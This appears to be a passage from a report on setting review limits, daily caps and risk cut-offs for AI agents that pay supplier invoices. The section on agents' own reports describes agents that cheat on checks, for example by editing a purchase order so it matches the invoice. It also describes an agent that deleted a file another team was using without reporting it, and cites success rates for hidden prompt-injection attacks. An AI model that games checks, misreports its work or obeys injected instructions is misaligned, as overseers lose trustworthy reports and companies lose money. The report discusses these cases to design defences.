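Suppose the invented company runs 1,000 invoices worth $2.05 million through shadow mode and finds that the system made the wrong decision on ten. Nine of those ten invoices average $200, and the other is for $40,000. The error rate by count is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. By value, it is $41,800 out of $2.05 million, or about 2%.

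The rate by count shows how often the system fails, while the rate by value is closer to what the failures could cost. The $40,000 invoice makes up 96% of the wrong value, so the rate by value depends almost entirely on one decision. Without that error, the rate would be 0.09%, and with a second one like it, the rate would be 4%. The company should therefore report both rates and break them down by invoice size. A $500 limit would send the $40,000 invoice to a person anyway, so the company can learn little from that error about the risk of letting the system pay small invoices.

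Counting the full value of each wrong invoice can also overstate the error. If the system would have paid the whole $40,000 to a fraudster, the full amount counts. If it would have paid the right supplier 10% too much, only $4,000 was at stake, and the rate by value falls to about 0.3% even if the nine small invoices were entirely wrong. It makes sense to record both the invoice amount and the amount that would have been paid in error. How much the company could recover afterwards matters more for setting the limit than for measuring the error rate.

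### What published tests show

Researchers published several tests of AI on finance work in 2026, and the scores range from poor to nearly perfect depending on the task.

APEX-Accounting is among the hardest accounting benchmarks. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, such as reconciling accounts or posting supplier bills, and ran each task eight times per model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria and got everything right on the first try in 9.5% of tasks. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks fully right all eight times.

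Scores have risen since July. Gemini 4 Argon now leads Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, meeting 71.5% of criteria, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. The test has shrunk to 100 tasks, so the July and current scores aren't strictly comparable. The best models still complete only a small share of tasks fully on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

*FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on combining evidence from several documents into a balance sheet, and the best got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. When the researchers gave models feedback on how their totals differed from a correct ledger, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents. A company that adds a tool to fix one kind of error should therefore repeat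 the whole test.

In one of the easier tests, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) used 1,980 synthetic invoice-reconciliation cases to measure whether models call their software tools reliably. Even a fairly small, older model succeeded in about 97% of them. Similarly, Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that none involved tool use and most were failures of reasoning. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds. A firm's own test should therefore include plenty of invoices where the documents are easy to read but the authority to pay is in doubt.

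*FORCE-Bench* (2026) uses questions closer to a firm's daily records, such as how many supplier invoices await approval. A specialized finance agent scored 0.77 for accuracy on such questions. The score doesn't show how often the agent would make a wrong payment.

Consistency is a separate problem. In *CFAgentBench*, Srivastava (2026) ran three openly available models five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks. The best model succeeded on 67% of single attempts, but it succeeded all five times on only 38% of tasks, even with identical settings. These figures are imprecise because there were only 40 tasks. A company pays each invoice only once, so its error rate depends on first attempts, but it can easily replay the same invoices several times to check whether the decisions keep changing, in which case the correct ones were partly luck.

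A firm can't use any of these scores in place of its own error rate, and it isn't clear whether they would overstate or understate a system's accuracy on the firm's own work. APEX-Accounting probably understates performance on routine invoices. Its tasks take several steps and draw on seven or eight files on average, and Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest of the fictional companies they had created, because models did too well on the rest. They also removed tasks in which the model should ask for clarification or decline, so the scores don't measure an ability that a company relies on when it lets a system refer doubtful invoices to staff.

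Real companies' records also make the work harder than it is in most tests. Srivastava notes that each construction firm has its own tables linking jobs, cost codes and suppliers, and that one subcontractor can appear under four ID numbers and three spellings. An agent that relies on similar names to find a match will sometimes pay the wrong supplier. Published tests help a firm choose which models to try and which difficult cases to include in its own tests, but it then needs to test the models on its own invoices.

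### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent that finishes a batch of invoices usually reports that it checked and matched them all. The company shouldn't count that report as a test result, because agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task properly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most of the rates below come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

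| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that training often rewards a model for passing a check, so it can learn to pass without doing the work. The company adds that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents have many chances to cheat each day.

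These rates don't apply directly to invoices, so GPT-6.2 Astra won't necessarily misreport 0.8% of them. Rates also vary by test. On CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the lowest rate was 11%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. But the differences between models were very large on both tests, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

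Accuracy scores don't measure how well a model resists hostile instructions hidden in its input. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the top score, 59.8%, on a banking-support test that Mercor lists, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.1%. But Fakti.bg reports that when Gray Swan hid such instructions in the models' input, the attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi and 2.3% of the time against Gemini. That difference matters far more than 1.7 points of accuracy for a system that reads documents from strangers.

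An invoice agent told to match every invoice to a purchase order can cheat by changing the quantity on the order to agree with the invoice, and then truthfully reporting a match. Srivastava's test guards against this by comparing the changes in the records after each task with a list of changes the agent should make and a list of changes it must not make. A company can do the same with software that the agent cannot alter. In shadow mode, where the agent changes nothing, the company can compare the checks the agent reports with the log of files it opened, to catch an agent that reports checking a delivery without opening the delivery note.

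## Setting the first dollar limit

A review is worth paying for when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. At the invented company a review costs $8, so the dollar limit should be the invoice amount at which a review prevents an average of $8 in losses. Reviewing smaller invoices would cost more than it saved.

### The break-even rule

If a system is wrong 1% of the time and the loss share (the part of a wrongly paid amount that the company never recovers) is 50%, paying a $1,000 invoice without review loses the company $5 on average ($1,000 × 1% × 50%). With a catch rate (the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer detects) of 80%, a review would prevent $4 of that loss but cost $8. On a $4,000 invoice, the same $8 review would save $16.

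Review pays when error rate × loss share × catch rate × amount is more than the cost of a review. Dividing the cost by the first three terms gives the limit:

dollar limit = review cost ÷ (error rate × loss share × catch rate)

With a 1% error rate, the limit is $8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8), or $2,000. A cautious company would replace the measured error rate with the upper confidence bound, the highest rate compatible with its test results at 95% confidence. If that bound is 3%, the limit drops to about $667, and the company starts at $500.

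The rule resembles an older one for factory parts. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either all incoming parts or none. With invoices, a mistake costs more on a large one, so the company reviews all those above a certain amount and none below it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for data that software reads from financial documents. Review is worthwhile if its cost, plus the loss that remains after it, is less than the expected loss from accepting the software's answer.

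Applied to a whole month of invoices, the rule gives these figures, assuming the same error rate for every size of invoice:

| Invoice amount | Cost of reviewing all of them | Loss prevented at 1% errors | Loss prevented at 3% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 | $48,000 | $4,800 | $14,400 |
| $500 to $2,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | $9,600 | $19,200 | $57,600 |
| Above $10,000 | $2,400 | $48,000 | $144,000 |

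Reviewing invoices under $500 loses money whether the true error rate is 1% or 3%, and reviewing those above $2,000 saves money at both rates. Only the invoices in between are in doubt. The company loses $10,000 a month if it reviews them and the true rate is 1%, or if it doesn't and the true rate is 3%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a paper on when language models should hand decisions to people, proves more generally that a consistent bias in the estimate of a model's reliability raises expected cost, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

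Average cost alone is therefore a weak reason to choose $500 over $2,000, especially as 3% is a pessimistic figure. The better reasons are that the company can raise the limit later but can't get stolen money back, and that the rule omits several costs. A $500 limit also provides most of the savings, between $33,600 and $43,200 a month after subtracting the cost of the extra errors.

### How the limit moves with each input

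The table below changes one input at a time, starting from the cautious limit of $667.

| Input | Starting value | New value | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 0.5% | $4,000 |
| Error rate | 3% | 5% | $400 |
| Loss share | 50% | 20% | $1,667 |
| Loss share | 50% | 90% | $370 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | $1,333 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 95% | $561 |
| Review cost | $8 | $4 | $333 |
| Review cost | $8 | $20 | $1,667 |

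If reviewers become careless and catch only 40% of errors, the limit doubles because a review is now worth half as much. Automatic payment is no safer, since a $1,000 invoice still carries an expected loss of $15 at a 3% error rate. A company can measure its catch rate by planting known errors, and if the rate is low, it should try to improve the reviews before raising the limit.

The rule also counts the whole invoice as wrongly paid whenever there is an error. If every error were a 10% overpayment, the limit would be ten times higher. A company whose errors are mostly small overpayments can multiply the error rate by the average share of the invoice that the system gets wrong.

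None of the three rates can exceed 100%, so the limit can never fall below the cost of a review. An $8 check isn't worth making to prevent a $5 loss, even a certain one. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a fraud-detection test for agents that spend money, covers much smaller payments. Its synthetic traffic is modelled on a payment network where the median payment is $0.007, and it assumes that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors over the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for review, to protect $18 of payments. The paper concludes that, for payments this small, a person should examine an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than examine each payment. A similar approach would work for small invoices, because a reviewer could check a supplier's whole quarter at once and spread the cost over all its invoices.

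Staffing can also decide the limit. With a $500 limit, people must review 4,000 invoices a month, which takes about 533 hours. If the company has only 200 hours, it can review 1,500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), on when an AI classifier should hand cases to people, proves that a limited team should take the cases with the largest expected saving. If the error rate is the same for invoices of all sizes, those are the 1,500 invoices above $2,000, so the limit would be $2,000. A staff shortage is a poor reason for that limit if the error rate could be 3%, because at that rate reviewing the other 2,500 invoices would cost $20,000 a month and prevent $30,000 of loss.

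### How much of the money comes back

The loss share is probably the hardest of the four inputs to estimate. The Association for Financial Professionals, a body for corporate finance staff, surveys companies every year about payments fraud. AFP (2026) found that of the organizations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 30% recovered more than three quarters of the lost money and 20% recovered nothing. Organizations with revenue under $1 billion did worse, with 24% recovering nothing and another 24% recovering less than a tenth. Recovery also varies from year to year. According to AFP (2025), 41% of organizations recovered at least three quarters of their losses in 2023, but only 22% did in 2024.

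These are shares of organizations, not of dollars, and they cover only fraud. Money lost through honest mistakes is usually easier to recover. The invented company's 50% loss share could arise if 40% of the wrongly paid money went to thieves who kept 95% of it, and 60% went to genuine suppliers who kept 20%. The company should replace these guesses with its own records of what it got back.

How soon the company notices a bad payment matters too. Many US businesses pay suppliers through ACH, a network for batches of bank transfers, under rules written by the industry body Nacha. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists the mistakes a payer may reverse, which include duplicates, wrong amounts and payments to an account other than the intended one. A payment made exactly as a forged invoice instructed fits none of these very well. The company must make a reversal within five banking days of settlement,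 according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), but the recipient's bank doesn't have to process it and may send it back if the account is empty.

The paying bank can instead ask the recipient's bank to return the money. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024) describes a rule that, since April 2025, has required the recipient's bank to answer within ten banking days, but that bank can refuse. A duplicate payment that staff find on Tuesday may therefore be reversible, while recovering one that turns up in a quarterly supplier statement depends on the supplier's goodwill.

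### Who is liable for an agent's mistake

In 2026, the company should generally assume that neither its bank nor its AI vendor will cover the loss if the recipient keeps the money, and set the loss share accordingly.

For US business payments, the main rule is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. A company and its bank can agree on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order that passes generally binds the company "whether or not authorized" (Arizona State Legislature, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*). An agent that uses the company's own credentials will normally pass. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the US law firm Goodwin, calls this part of the law largely settled. A customer who hands credentials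 to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments unless the bank broke its own procedures or had notice that the customer had withdrawn permission.

Banks set out their policies on outside AI agents in the autumn of 2026, after Meta launched an AI assistant that could act in customers' accounts. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October that they don't let outside agents act in customer accounts. Wells Fargo's terms, effective November 24, allow agents at the customer's own risk and treat every transaction they start as authorized. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens have since changed their terms to make customers responsible for outside agents' mistakes. Citi makes an exception for its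 own AI tools.

Most of the attention has been on consumers, but The National Law Review suggests that banks consider similar clauses for treasury management agreements, the contracts that govern business payments. A company should read its agreement before connecting an agent, because the bank may not allow the connection.

The vendor's liability is less settled. Goodwin expects courts to resolve disputes between users and providers of payment agents case by case, based on what the user asked for and what records exist. A contract may decide the matter before a court does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes commercial terms from a major AI provider that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill the firm also discusses, is aimed at agents that hack into other systems, so it would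 do little for a company that paid an invoice twice.

In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on October 6, 2026, UK ministers asked whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorized payments need updating for AI agents. Some of the hardest cases involve payments that were authorized in a broad sense. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice matching a purchase order while the company disputes the goods. The law firm recommends contracts that state who bears losses and recovery costs, because otherwise every firm in the payment chain may describe itself as only a technical intermediary.

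Cards may become an exception. American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by registered AI agents' errors, provided the agent sends proof of what the customer wanted. The company says it will offer this protection "in the future", but the personal-finance magazine Kiplinger describes it as the only card provider currently doing so. A business would need to check whether the protection has started and whether it covers corporate cards.

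Reimbursement raises the limit by lowering the loss share. If a vendor agreed to refund half of the invented company's unrecovered losses, the loss share would fall from 50% to 25% and the cautious limit would double to $1,333. But software contracts often cap the vendor's total liability, sometimes at a year's fees. The refunds might cover scattered mistakes but run out after one large fault, so the company shouldn't rely on them when calculating the cumulative cap.

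### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule uses averages, so it gives the same limit for two different systems. One makes mistakes on 3% of invoices, spread evenly over the year. The other makes no mistakes for most of the year, then gets every small invoice wrong for a week and a half. The yearly loss is about the same, but the second system could empty an account before anyone reacts. The catch rate is also an average, and it is probably lowest for skilful forgeries, which are among the most expensive mistakes.

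Errors can also spread, since an agent that uses last month's payment as a guide may repeat an overpayment every month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple cost model. Without the effect, the cheapest policy is again to review everything or nothing, but including it makes it cheapest to review about a fifth of actions, even when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is only about a third of the cost of a review. The figures are illustrative, but they support checking a few small invoices that the break-even rule would leave unchecked.

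Some costs don't grow with the invoice. A wrong $50 payment can take as long to trace and correct as a wrong $5,000 one. The company can add a fixed cost per error:

dollar limit = (review cost ÷ (error rate × catch rate) − fixed cost per error) ÷ loss share

Staff time costs the company $1 a minute. If each error takes 80 minutes to correct, the cautious limit falls from $667 to about $507, which leaves almost no margin above the $500 starting figure. If each error cost $333 or more to correct, the company would have to review every invoice.

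The fixed cost should also include harm to other people. A small supplier that the system underpays may be unable to pay its own staff, and a customer wrongly refused a refund may leave. The company can put a price on the lost business, but the harm to the supplier is harder to price. A company that counts only its own losses will set the limit too high.

Review also has hidden costs, which justify a higher limit. If a supplier offers 2% off for quick payment and review delays a $620 invoice past the discount deadline, the company loses $12.40, more than the review itself costs. Reviewers can also introduce errors, for instance by changing an amount that was already right.

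Fraudsters also change their behaviour once they learn the limit, so a good test result from before the launch can't rule out losses from fraud. One forged invoice for $490 every working day would raise the error rate on small invoices by only 0.35 percentage points but cost $10,290 a month, compared with an expected loss of $6,000 on all small invoices at a 1% error rate.

### Deriving the cumulative cap

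To set a cumulative cap, the company begins with the largest loss it would accept from one fault. In the worst case, every automatic payment is wrong in full until somebody notices. The loss is then the daily total × the days it takes to detect the fault × the loss share, so:

daily cap = largest acceptable loss ÷ (days to detect × loss share)

The invented company is willing to lose $60,000, which is less than two months of its savings from automatic payment. It expects to find a serious fault within two days and to lose half the money paid out in that time, so it caps automatic payments at $60,000 ÷ (2 × 0.5), or $60,000 a day.

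At a $500 limit, the system pays $1.2 million a month, or about $57,000 a day over 21 working days, which is just under the cap. On a day 20% busier than average, about 43 invoices would have to wait until the next day or go to a person, which would do little harm.

A $2,000 limit is too high for this company at present. The system would pay about $176,000 a day, and a fault affecting every payment would lose $88,000 of that. To keep the loss within $60,000, the company would have to find the fault within about two thirds of a day. If it kept the cap instead, the system would stop each day after paying about a third of the money due. The company therefore has to detect faults faster before it raises its dollar limit, however accurate the system turns out to be.

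Slow detection lowers the cap sharply, because more faulty payments go out and the money becomes harder to recover. If a fault went unnoticed for ten days and the loss share rose to 70%, the cap would have to be about $8,600 a day, enough to cover roughly 43 of the 286 small invoices that arrive on an average day.

The 50% loss share is also too low for some faults. If someone redirected all the payments to thieves' accounts and the thieves kept 95%, two days at the cap would cost $114,000. The phone check on changed bank details has to prevent that.

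Banks already use caps of this kind. Nacha explains that the ACH rules require a bank to set exposure limits on the dollar value a business may send over a given period. The company could ask its bank for a low limit on the account its agent uses. It could also follow Kiplinger's advice to consumers to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance, topping it up to $60,000 each morning. Either cap would hold even if the company's own software failed.

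### Other ways firms choose the number

Many firms will never calculate a break-even point, and the easiest alternative is to copy the approval limits for staff. Managers and auditors already understand these limits, and somebody senior has already approved them. ProcureDesk's *Agentic AI in Accounts Payable*, a guide from a purchasing-software vendor, lists approval authority by amount among the controls that firms should keep with any agent. But a clerk's $1,000 limit reflects a clerk's speed and the colleagues who handle the other steps, so an agent given the same limit also needs at least a daily cap.

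ProcureDesk also says that a person should release every payment. If that meant fully reviewing every small invoice, the invented company would spend $48,000 a month to prevent at most $14,400 of loss. Releasing the day's payments as one file would cost far less, but wouldn't allow a person to check each invoice. ProcureDesk doesn't sell an autonomous payment agent, so it has a commercial reason to recommend caution, while vendors of such agents have a commercial reason to recommend less of it.

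Audit materiality is the size of misstatement that could change the decisions of a reader of the company's accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be $500,000 for a company that earns $10 million. This is useless as a limit on single invoices because almost every invoice would pass. It works better as a check on the yearly total of wrong payments. With a $500 limit and a 3% error rate, the invented company would wrongly pay $432,000 a year before recoveries, just below $500,000. With a $2,000 limit, it would wrongly pay about $1.3 million, and the finance chief would want to talk to the auditors before adopting that limit. Small frauds can matter to auditors for other reasons, so a total below materiality isn't automatically acceptable.

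Invoice-matching tolerances track the money at risk more closely. In three-way matching, software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, and a tolerance is the difference it accepts, such as 2% or $20. A $40,000 invoice that is $15 too high probably deserves less attention than a $600 invoice with no purchase order. The break-even rule can also set the tolerance. Once the software has found a difference, the error rate is 100%, so the limit is $8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8), or $20. Tolerances don't catch a forged invoice that copies a real order exactly. They also let suppliers pad their invoices, and if every supplier added 2%, the company would overpay by about $410,000 a month. A tolerance works best as an extra condition, so that the system pays without human review only if the invoice matches and is below the dollar limit.

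Finally, a firm can pick a round figure. This is defensible because staff will remember $500 and the inputs are too rough to justify $667, but fraudsters will guess round numbers first. The firm can then calculate the error rate at which its chosen limit would be the break-even point. With the invented company's other inputs, that rate is 4% for $500, 2% for $1,000 and 0.4% for $5,000. A manager who proposes $5,000 should be able to show test results that support an error rate that low.

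## Setting a risk cut-off alongside the dollar limit

Some invoices are far more likely to be wrong than others, but a dollar limit sorts them only by size. Suppose the invented company receives a $4,000 invoice, with a 0.2% chance of error, from a supplier it has paid every month for six years. By the break-even rule, a review would save $3.20 on average ($4,000 × 0.2% × 50% × 80%) and cost $8. A $300 invoice with a blurred scan and no purchase order might have a 10% chance of error, so reviewing it would save $12 on average. With a $500 limit, a person reviews the first invoice and the system pays the second without review, although only the second is worth reviewing.

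A risk cut-off limits the estimated chance of error or fraud instead of the amount. It would correct both mistakes if the company could estimate that chance well, but doing so is hard.

### Why the cut-off depends on the amount

Rearranging the break-even rule gives a cut-off for each invoice:

risk cut-off = review cost ÷ (amount × loss share × catch rate)

For the invented company this comes to $20 divided by the amount.

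| Invoice amount | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | 40% |
| $200 | 10% |
| $500 | 4% |
| $1,000 | 2% |
| $4,000 | 0.5% |
| $40,000 | 0.05% |

No single percentage suits all of these, but software often comes with a default. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype that filters out extracted data with a confidence score below 0.7 by default. That may be fine for data extraction. But if the invented company paid every invoice with a score above 0.7, and the score was accurate, it would accept up to a 30% chance of error on each invoice. A chance that high makes sense only for invoices below about $67.

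The idea of refusing uncertain cases comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision and gave weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject a case unless the probability of its best answer is above 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection as a fraction of the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the machine answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the estimate needs to be accurate mainly near the cut-off.

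An $8 review of the $4,000 invoice could prevent $1,600 of loss, so c is 0.5%, and the system should pay only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies by case, as it does here.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. A finance department could similarly set one cut-off for familiar suppliers and a stricter one for new suppliers.

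The cut-off should also account for reviewers' mistakes. The version of the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* assumes that a fixed share of cases is still wrong after review. If that share were 1%, reviewing a $40,000 invoice would be worth the cost only if its chance of error was above 1.04%, instead of 0.05%. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a reviewer who opens a correct invoice will usually leave it alone. But a company should find out how often its reviewers change a correct decision to a wrong one before it sends them invoices that the system almost always gets right.

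### Calibration and ranking

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match actual error rates. If it gives each of a set of invoices a 2% chance of error, about 2 in 100 should be wrong. A common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better.

Besides being calibrated, the scores have to rank risky invoices above safe ones. A system that is wrong on 1% of invoices and gives every invoice a 1% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which invoices to review. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

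Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to judge proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that 73% would work, but only 35% did. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from past scores to past results, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC, which measures ranking, was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. The corrected scores would match the overall failure rate but give a reviewer little help in choosing which solutions to check.

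### How well stated confidence predicts errors

The simplest way to get a risk score is to ask the model how sure it is. On short questions, the best models now answer this about as well as a person. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test. One volunteer is a weak human baseline, and some questions asked for things like the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, so the scores are more useful to a finance department for comparing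 models than for predicting how well they would judge their confidence on invoices.

Agents judge their chances of success less accurately on long tasks. In the programming test, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. In 62% of their predictions about failed solutions, the agents gave at least a 70% chance of success. Telling the agents to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost. An invoice agent could likewise look for reasons not to pay before it states its confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Claude models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, while most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling success from failure.

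Confidence can also be too low. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool for checking account statements whose average confidence was 0.781, although audit review found its extracted values 100% accurate. In accounts payable, where most invoices are easy, underconfidence on the easy ones would create needless reviews, and overconfidence on the few hard ones would let errors through.

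Better training may make a model's confidence estimates more reliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the model so that the two match reduced the calibration error, though a company using a commercial model usually has no access to its internals. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training an agent on whether its attempts eventually succeeded cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognize tasks it would fail, but it was less good at telling failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. In accounts payable, such an agent might recognize that handwritten invoices are difficult but be unable to tell which ones it has misread.

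### Other sources of a risk score

Two 2026 papers compared how well a model's stated confidence and other signals separate correctly read fields, such as the total or the due date, from misread ones. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on a public collection of real invoices. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC (2026), tested two small models on the same collection, on synthetic invoices and on advertising order forms.

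| Signal | AUROC, Kumar | AUROC, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.550–0.736 |
| Probabilities the model assigned to its own words | 0.705 | Not tested |
| Agreement between five runs | 0.744 | 0.544–0.728 |
| Separate scoring model | 0.928 | 0.908–0.996 |

The company can easily measure agreement between runs by having the model process the same invoice five times and counting how often the answer is the same. This exposes errors that vary from run to run but not those the model makes every time, and Jin and colleagues found that many reading errors recur in every run. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

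Reading a document in two different ways is more informative than reading it in five similar ways. Kumar's system prompts the model for each field by name, then separately prompts it to list whatever values the document contains. The first prompt tends to produce invented values for missing fields, and the second tends to miss inconspicuous values, so a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Jin and colleagues compare the answers of two models from different developers.

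A separate scoring model is a small conventional program trained on past readings that people have marked right or wrong. OCBC's uses 34 measurements, including how sharp the print is, whether the value sits where that field normally appears on similar documents, and whether a second AI model read the same value. In one case, Gemini mistook a document's print time for its issue date and reported 94% confidence, while the scoring model gave the answer an 8% chance of being right. The program can also list the measurements that lowered a score, which shows the reviewer where to look. But it needs many checked invoices, and it is weakest on unfamiliar layouts, such as the first invoice from a new supplier.

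Fixed rules are the cheapest option. Software can check that the subtotal and tax add up to the total, that the date exists and the bank account number has valid check digits. These rules added little in OCBC's test because the misread values usually looked valid. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* also warns that totals that don't add up may be the supplier's own mistake, and that totals can add up by coincidence even when a value is wrong.

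All of these scores measure only whether the software read the invoice correctly, so a forged invoice in clean type would probably score very well. The company therefore needs a separate estimate of fraud risk, and the phone check on new suppliers and changed bank details should apply whatever the score.

Scores for single fields also overstate confidence in the whole invoice. If five fields each have a 99% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 95%. Averaging the field scores would hide the problem, since a high score for a clearly printed date could offset a low score for the account number. The company should calibrate one score for the whole decision to pay, and still require a review if any critical field is in doubt.

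### Choosing a cut-off with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a cut-off that keeps average errors below a target even if the score itself is badly calibrated. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced it as an extension of conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to uncertain predictions. For invoices, it would work like this:

1. Collect recent invoices for which the company knows the right decision, leaving out any it used to build the score.
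2. Set a target for wrong automatic payments, for example 0.5% of all invoices.
3. For each possible cut-off, count how many of the collected invoices the system would have paid wrongly.
4. Add one to that count and divide by the number of invoices plus one. This treats the next invoice as if it were an error, which matters most when the sample is small.
5. Choose the loosest cut-off for which the result is no higher than the target.

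Suppose the invented company tries this on 1,000 invoices, ten of which the system gets wrong.

| Pay automatically if the estimated chance of error is at most | Paid automatically | Paid wrongly | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 1 | 0.20% |
| 1% | 620 | 2 | 0.30% |
| 2% | 780 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 4% | 930 | 7 | 0.80% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.10% |

The company would choose 2%. With only 100 invoices, the result of step 4 would be at least 1% even if the system made no mistakes, so no cut-off could meet the target and a person would have to review everything. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general formula behind steps 3 to 5.

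The target in this example is a share of all invoices, including those that people review. If a poor score meant that the system paid only 100 of the 1,000 invoices, and four of those payments were wrong, the result would still be 0.5%, although the error rate among automatic payments would be 4%. Jin and colleagues use a related method that limits the error rate among accepted fields instead. With a limit of 10%, their system accepted 49–72% of fields without review, compared with 0.1–7.0% using the models' own confidence signals. On the real invoices, a limit of 5% reduced the share accepted to 28%. Even 5% is far too high for most payments, so a company with a stricter target would need a better score or many more reviews.

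The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a particular month may be worse, and a few very expensive errors can occur without breaking the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss in the worst cases, which is closer to what a finance chief worries about.

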